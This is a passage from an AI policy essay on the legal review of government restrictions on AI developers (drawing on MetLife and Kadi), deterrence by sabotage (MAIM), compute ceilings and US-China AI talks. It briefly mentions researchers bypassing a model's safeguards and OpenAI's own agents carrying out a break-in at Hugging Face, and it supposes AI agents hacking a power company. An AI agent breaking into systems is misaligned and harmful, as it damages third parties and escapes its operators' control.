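American courts have already reviewed a designation based on fear of a future catastrophe. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, and let it designate nonbank companies whose collapse could threaten the financial system. Designated companies came under Federal Reserve supervision. In December 2014, after a hearing, the Council voted nine to one to designate the insurer MetLife. The dissenter held the seat Congress had reserved for an insurance expert.

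MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The Council had said in its published guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its method. It also assumed heavy losses for other firms without estimating them properly, and refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that the Council had to follow its own method or explain why it had departed from it, but she didn't decide whether MetLife was dangerous.

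The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under Trump. By that October the Council had removed its last remaining designation of this kind. In 2019 it promised to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before making new designations, then withdrew that promise in 2023 under Biden. Jack Lew, the Treasury Secretary when Collyer ruled, thought her decision weakened a protection the country had needed since the crisis. MetLife's survival since then can't show whether he was wrong.

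Collyer could find the fault because the Council had published its method. A developer that the NSA designated under Executive Order 14409 would have no published method to compare with its designation, even if the order let it sue. Collyer's ruling also makes the incentive in the FRONTIER Act look worse, because it would be harder to show that a department had contradicted itself if it had published no methods.

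### Kadi and the missing hearing

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets within days. Nobody told him what the evidence was. He lost his first case in 2005, but in September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The EU had argued that it was only carrying out a binding UN decision, but the court held that the EU still had to respect fundamental rights in doing so.

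The judges accepted that officials need not warn someone before freezing his money, because he would then move it. But they had to give him the reasons at the time or soon afterwards, so that he could reply and a court could review them. The EU had not done so, and had therefore also restricted his property without justification.

The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, invited his comments and relisted him that November. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN removed him from its list in 2012, and the following year the Court of Justice upheld that ruling because the authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations. By then the Security Council had appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, partly in response to such cases.

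The second case shows that a hearing can be an empty formality. Kadi received one in 2008 but stayed on the list, and he made progress only when judges demanded evidence. The argument for acting without warning is also weaker for most AI models than it was for his money, because a developer that hears a restriction is coming can't hide a hosted model in another country overnight. But it could publish the weights, and a warning might also alert a spy already using the model.

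### Whether courts are fast enough

A court ruled on MetLife's designation more than 15 months after it was made, and Kadi first won in court nearly seven years after the EU froze his assets. AI models may be obsolete after delays that long. But Judge Lin temporarily blocked the March measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary.

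Cimino compared the draft to the law on urgent dangers at work. Under that law, the Labor Secretary asks a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can grant an order of up to five days without hearing the employer first. thezvi objects that AI accidents may be impossible to undo and need a faster procedure than workplace hazards. A judge would also find it harder to assess a hacking test than a collapsing trench, and would probably rely heavily on the evaluator.

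To meet most of this objection, an order could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirms it. A mistaken order would burden the developer for two weeks, but the public would not have to wait for a judge during an attack. A judge could reasonably lift a doubtful order against a hosted model, but it would make sense to keep an order against publishing weights in place until the hearing was over.

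A weakness of quick review is that judges who have two weeks and a warning about national security may approve almost anything. The D.C. Circuit had a month to consider Anthropic's request and still sided with the Pentagon in April.

### Evidence that officials want to keep secret

Officials can reply that a hearing might do harm, because explaining in open court how researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have taught others how to do it.

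This is a good reason to exclude the public but a poor one to exclude the developer, because Anthropic could hardly repair a bypass that nobody had described to it. Officials have a better case for withholding an informant's name or an unrepaired flaw in a power company's equipment, but even then they can usually disclose something. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a US naval site, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to see the secret material on behalf of the excluded party, though the lawyer generally can't discuss it with the client afterwards.

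Publication can also be delayed. Collyer's opinion stayed under seal for about a week while the parties checked it for confidential information. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and an AI law could set a similar period after a repair. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions and a justification for each. It has no such rule for provisional orders, which are the most likely to resemble the June letter. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but not to the public.

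These arrangements make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. A judge hears from fewer experts in a closed hearing than in open court, and delayed publication comes too late to help the company in the case. It mainly helps the next company, which can use it to show that officials applied a different standard the year before.

### A record of use

The argument about abuse rests on a handful of cases, most of them from one administration's dealings with one company. A useful record would show, for every order, what officials knew when they signed it, how soon the developer saw the evidence, what a judge decided, and how long the restriction lasted after the developer fixed the problem. It would also list comparable models that officials didn't restrict. Critics of the power would have strong evidence if officials repeatedly restricted companies that had quarrelled with the White House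 but not their equally capable competitors. The case for the power would be stronger if later investigations usually confirmed the danger and officials lifted orders promptly. Cases where a judge refused an order and the model then did serious harm would count against requiring a judge's permission first.

Such evidence would accumulate slowly. Suppose officials issued three orders a year and reviewers found none of the first 15 abusive. The true rate of abuse could still be as high as 18 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Congress would probably learn more from a few well-documented cases than from the overall rate.

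The record would also have to include requests that never became orders. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to, and no statute required anyone to record the reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a report every six months on the orders issued under it, but a Secretary who got the same result by asking a company informally would not have to report the request.

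## Does a security framing help or hinder agreement between states?

A judge in Washington can end an American restriction but has no authority over a model trained in Beijing. If frontier AI endangers people everywhere, the United States and China will have to reach some agreement, even though each regards the other as its main competitor. Alarm about AI could push them towards a deal, or it could convince each that it must not fall behind.

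### When humanity is the thing to protect

Securitisation usually concerns a threat to a single state or nation. In a 2009 article in the Review of International Studies, Buzan and Wæver used "macrosecuritisation" for claims that something larger is under threat. Their main example was the Cold War, in which each side said a whole way of life was at stake and governments treated many local quarrels as part of that struggle. They also discussed the campaign against nuclear weapons and warnings about global warming, which present humanity as in danger. In debates about AI, "macrosecuritisation" usually has this narrower meaning of a claimed threat to humanity.

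Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked in his 2023 doctoral thesis why great powers so often fail to act on dangers of this kind. In his account, leaders hear two competing claims about a dangerous technology: that it threatens everyone, and that a rival might get ahead in it. When leaders give more weight to the second, they develop the technology faster.

His clearest case is atomic energy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. Neither would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history.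 In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe put some of the blame on secrecy and domestic politics, and point out that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

Sears compares this with later episodes, asking whether the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger and whether they then acted together. The table covers five of these episodes and adds what a great power stood to gain by carrying on. Those gains may explain the outcomes just as well as the framing does.

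| Episode | What a great power gained by carrying on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1940s | A decisive weapon | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, to 1972 | Little, if it had nuclear weapons | A ban without inspections |
| Ozone layer, 1980s | Cheap chemicals that industry could replace | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
| Global warming, to 1992 | Cheap energy | A convention with no binding limits on emissions |
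| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Deterrence | A treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined |

States agreed to stop where they had the least to lose. Leaders may talk about national security because a technology is valuable to them, in which case different language would not have changed the outcome. To show that the framing matters by itself, Sears would need a case in which great powers gave up something they thought vital because they accepted that it threatened everyone, and his list doesn't contain a clear one.

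### The germ weapons that Nixon gave up

The opposite view is that fear sometimes leads governments to make treaties. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in the summer of 1969. On 25 November that year, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Soviet Union had insisted that the same treaty cover chemical weapons, but dropped the demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

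National interest was a major reason for Nixon's decision. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon made a moral case as well, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Scientists had lobbied against the programme, and the public was angry after nerve agent from an army test site apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

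The order of events fits the claim that national security reasoning can lead to agreement, but fear of the Soviet Union wasn't the main reason. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he didn't think he needed them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992.

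Something similar might work for an AI model's ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has much to gain from amateurs making them. It is less likely to work for hacking, which both governments' intelligence services value.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example of fear producing agreement. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from everyone else. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

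### Threatening to stop a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to base stability on mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state about to build AI far beyond human ability threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. If it keeps control, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone may suffer. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and large AI projects are hard to protect. A government that understands this should not expect an attempt to work, so it should not make one.

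Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as both a description of the current situation and advice. It only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states maintain a threat of preventive action against a project that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

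Deterrence is hard to achieve when the prize is large. Let G be the prize a government expects from an unopposed bid, L its loss if rivals wreck the project, and p the chance that they do. The bid looks worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so deterrence requires p to be above G / (G + L). If the prize is worth nine times the loss, p has to exceed 90 percent. To wreck the project, rivals must notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance (an invented and rather generous figure), p is only about 73 percent, which would deter a government only if the prize were worth less than about 2.7 times the loss.

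Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in a 2025 essay that a state may overlook a breakthrough that needs little hardware, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in an essay that year that frontier projects need enormous data centres and many employees, so spies have plenty to look for.

For very large sites, the 2026 evidence supports him. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One automated classifier detected every facility above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or a supermarket. But Arnold's objection is mostly about knowing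 what runs inside a data centre, which is different from seeing the building.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the strategy doesn't say clearly enough what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the obvious line is AI research that runs without people, and that states have always tolerated some vagueness in nuclear deterrence. That line was easier to imagine in 2025. Companies now automate parts of their research month by month, so a government would have to decide how much automation would justify an attack, and its rival might decide differently.

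Escalation is the most serious worry. Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, warned that attacks on AI projects could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be tempted to attack anyway, so it is safer to discuss the steps beforehand and keep the early ones limited. This seems right but incomplete, because the target also has to recognise that a limited step is limited.

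The break-in at Hugging Face shows why a security framing might not help states agree, since even OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were responsible. In a November article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar accident was not a deliberate attack. That assurance would be much harder to believe if both governments had announced that they might sabotage each other's AI projects.

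### Ceilings a thousandfold apart

Some researchers would rather have governments agree on a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling on the compute used in any training run. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, and Anthony Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues each propose 10^27.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid developers to repeat training runs they have already done many times. GPT-4, from 2023, is above 10^25. Scher and colleagues want to stop the general advance of AI, and they would also monitor training from 10^22 upwards and keep track of where AI researchers work. A limit of 10^27 is about twice what Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, so nearly every existing model is below it. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would let development continue under licence from 10^25 and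 forbid only the next large step. Al Ramiah and colleagues would make 10^25 an absolute ceiling, while the EU requires developers to notify the Commission when they reach it.

The spread also reflects how much margin each proposal leaves for better training methods. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, as in the earlier example, training that takes 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about four to six years.

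Stricter ceilings are harder to police. The table uses the earlier example's assumption that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

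Anyone secretly trying to pass 10^27 operations within a year would need close to 100,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that size would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. Someone trying to pass 10^24 could use 1,000 chips for a month in an ordinary-looking building. To enforce the lower threshold, inspectors would need access to a great many ordinary buildings, which a rival state is likely to call spying.

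Better records of who owns chips would help, because a handful of companies make the advanced ones. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, enough for a thousand hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. They don't say how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after someone caught a violation, and Baruch's plan failed over similar questions.

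### One dialogue, two names

The two governments have agreed to far less. They held a first conversation about AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

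The United States and China use different names for their dialogue on AI. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes "a dialogue on artificial intelligence". The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using the term artificial intelligence (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), while Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation".

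The names have done no visible harm so far, and the two accounts of what the leaders agreed are otherwise close. A more practical problem is that neither side has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for passing reports on. An international warning system would therefore depend on domestic reporting rules, which several American states have but the federal government does not.

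On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

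Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The understanding is broader than that of November 2024, when President Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding was in writing, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from Shenzhen mentions the new one.

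The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese paper UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a result. Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the chip rules were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*).

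Meanwhile, military contacts between the United States and China have grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports two meetings, one in Washington in early November on crisis communication and one in Shanghai later that month on dangerous encounters at sea. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Both Sears and his opponents can find support in this. The leaders talk about a shared danger, but Washington restricts chips because it regards China as a threat. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up (VOA). But officials have kept talking through a new round of chip controls.

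### How to tell whether the framing helped

The dialogue is about three months old, and nobody can test how it would have gone with calmer language. The exchange of testing methods could still provide evidence, because the most important American test, the NSA's cyber benchmark, is classified. If American negotiators refuse to discuss cyber testing for that reason, the security framing will have directly hindered cooperation. If the two sides share methods for detecting help with biological weapons but not with hacking, that will support the lesson of 1969, that governments cooperate where they have least to lose.

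Beijing might also suspend the dialogue in response to chip controls, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Suspending the AI dialogue would be strong evidence for Sears, particularly if Chinese officials had been willing to go further beforehand. A binding limit on training or military use would be strong evidence against him if both governments still thought AI vital to their power when they agreed to it. Records of the negotiations could show whether negotiators made concessions out of fear of the other side or fear of the technology, but historians usually wait decades for such records.

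An accident would show sooner whether a security framing helps or hinders. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. If Washington contacted Beijing through the channel within hours and Beijing refrained from retaliating, the framing would have helped by giving the two governments a way to reach each other. If American officials kept quiet to protect classified details and China took the break-in for an attack, the framing would have made things worse.

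Deterrence by sabotage is harder to judge because, if no state makes a bid for dominance, observers can't tell whether the threat worked or no state was able to try. The most useful evidence would be internal government papers showing that a state slowed a project because it feared attack.
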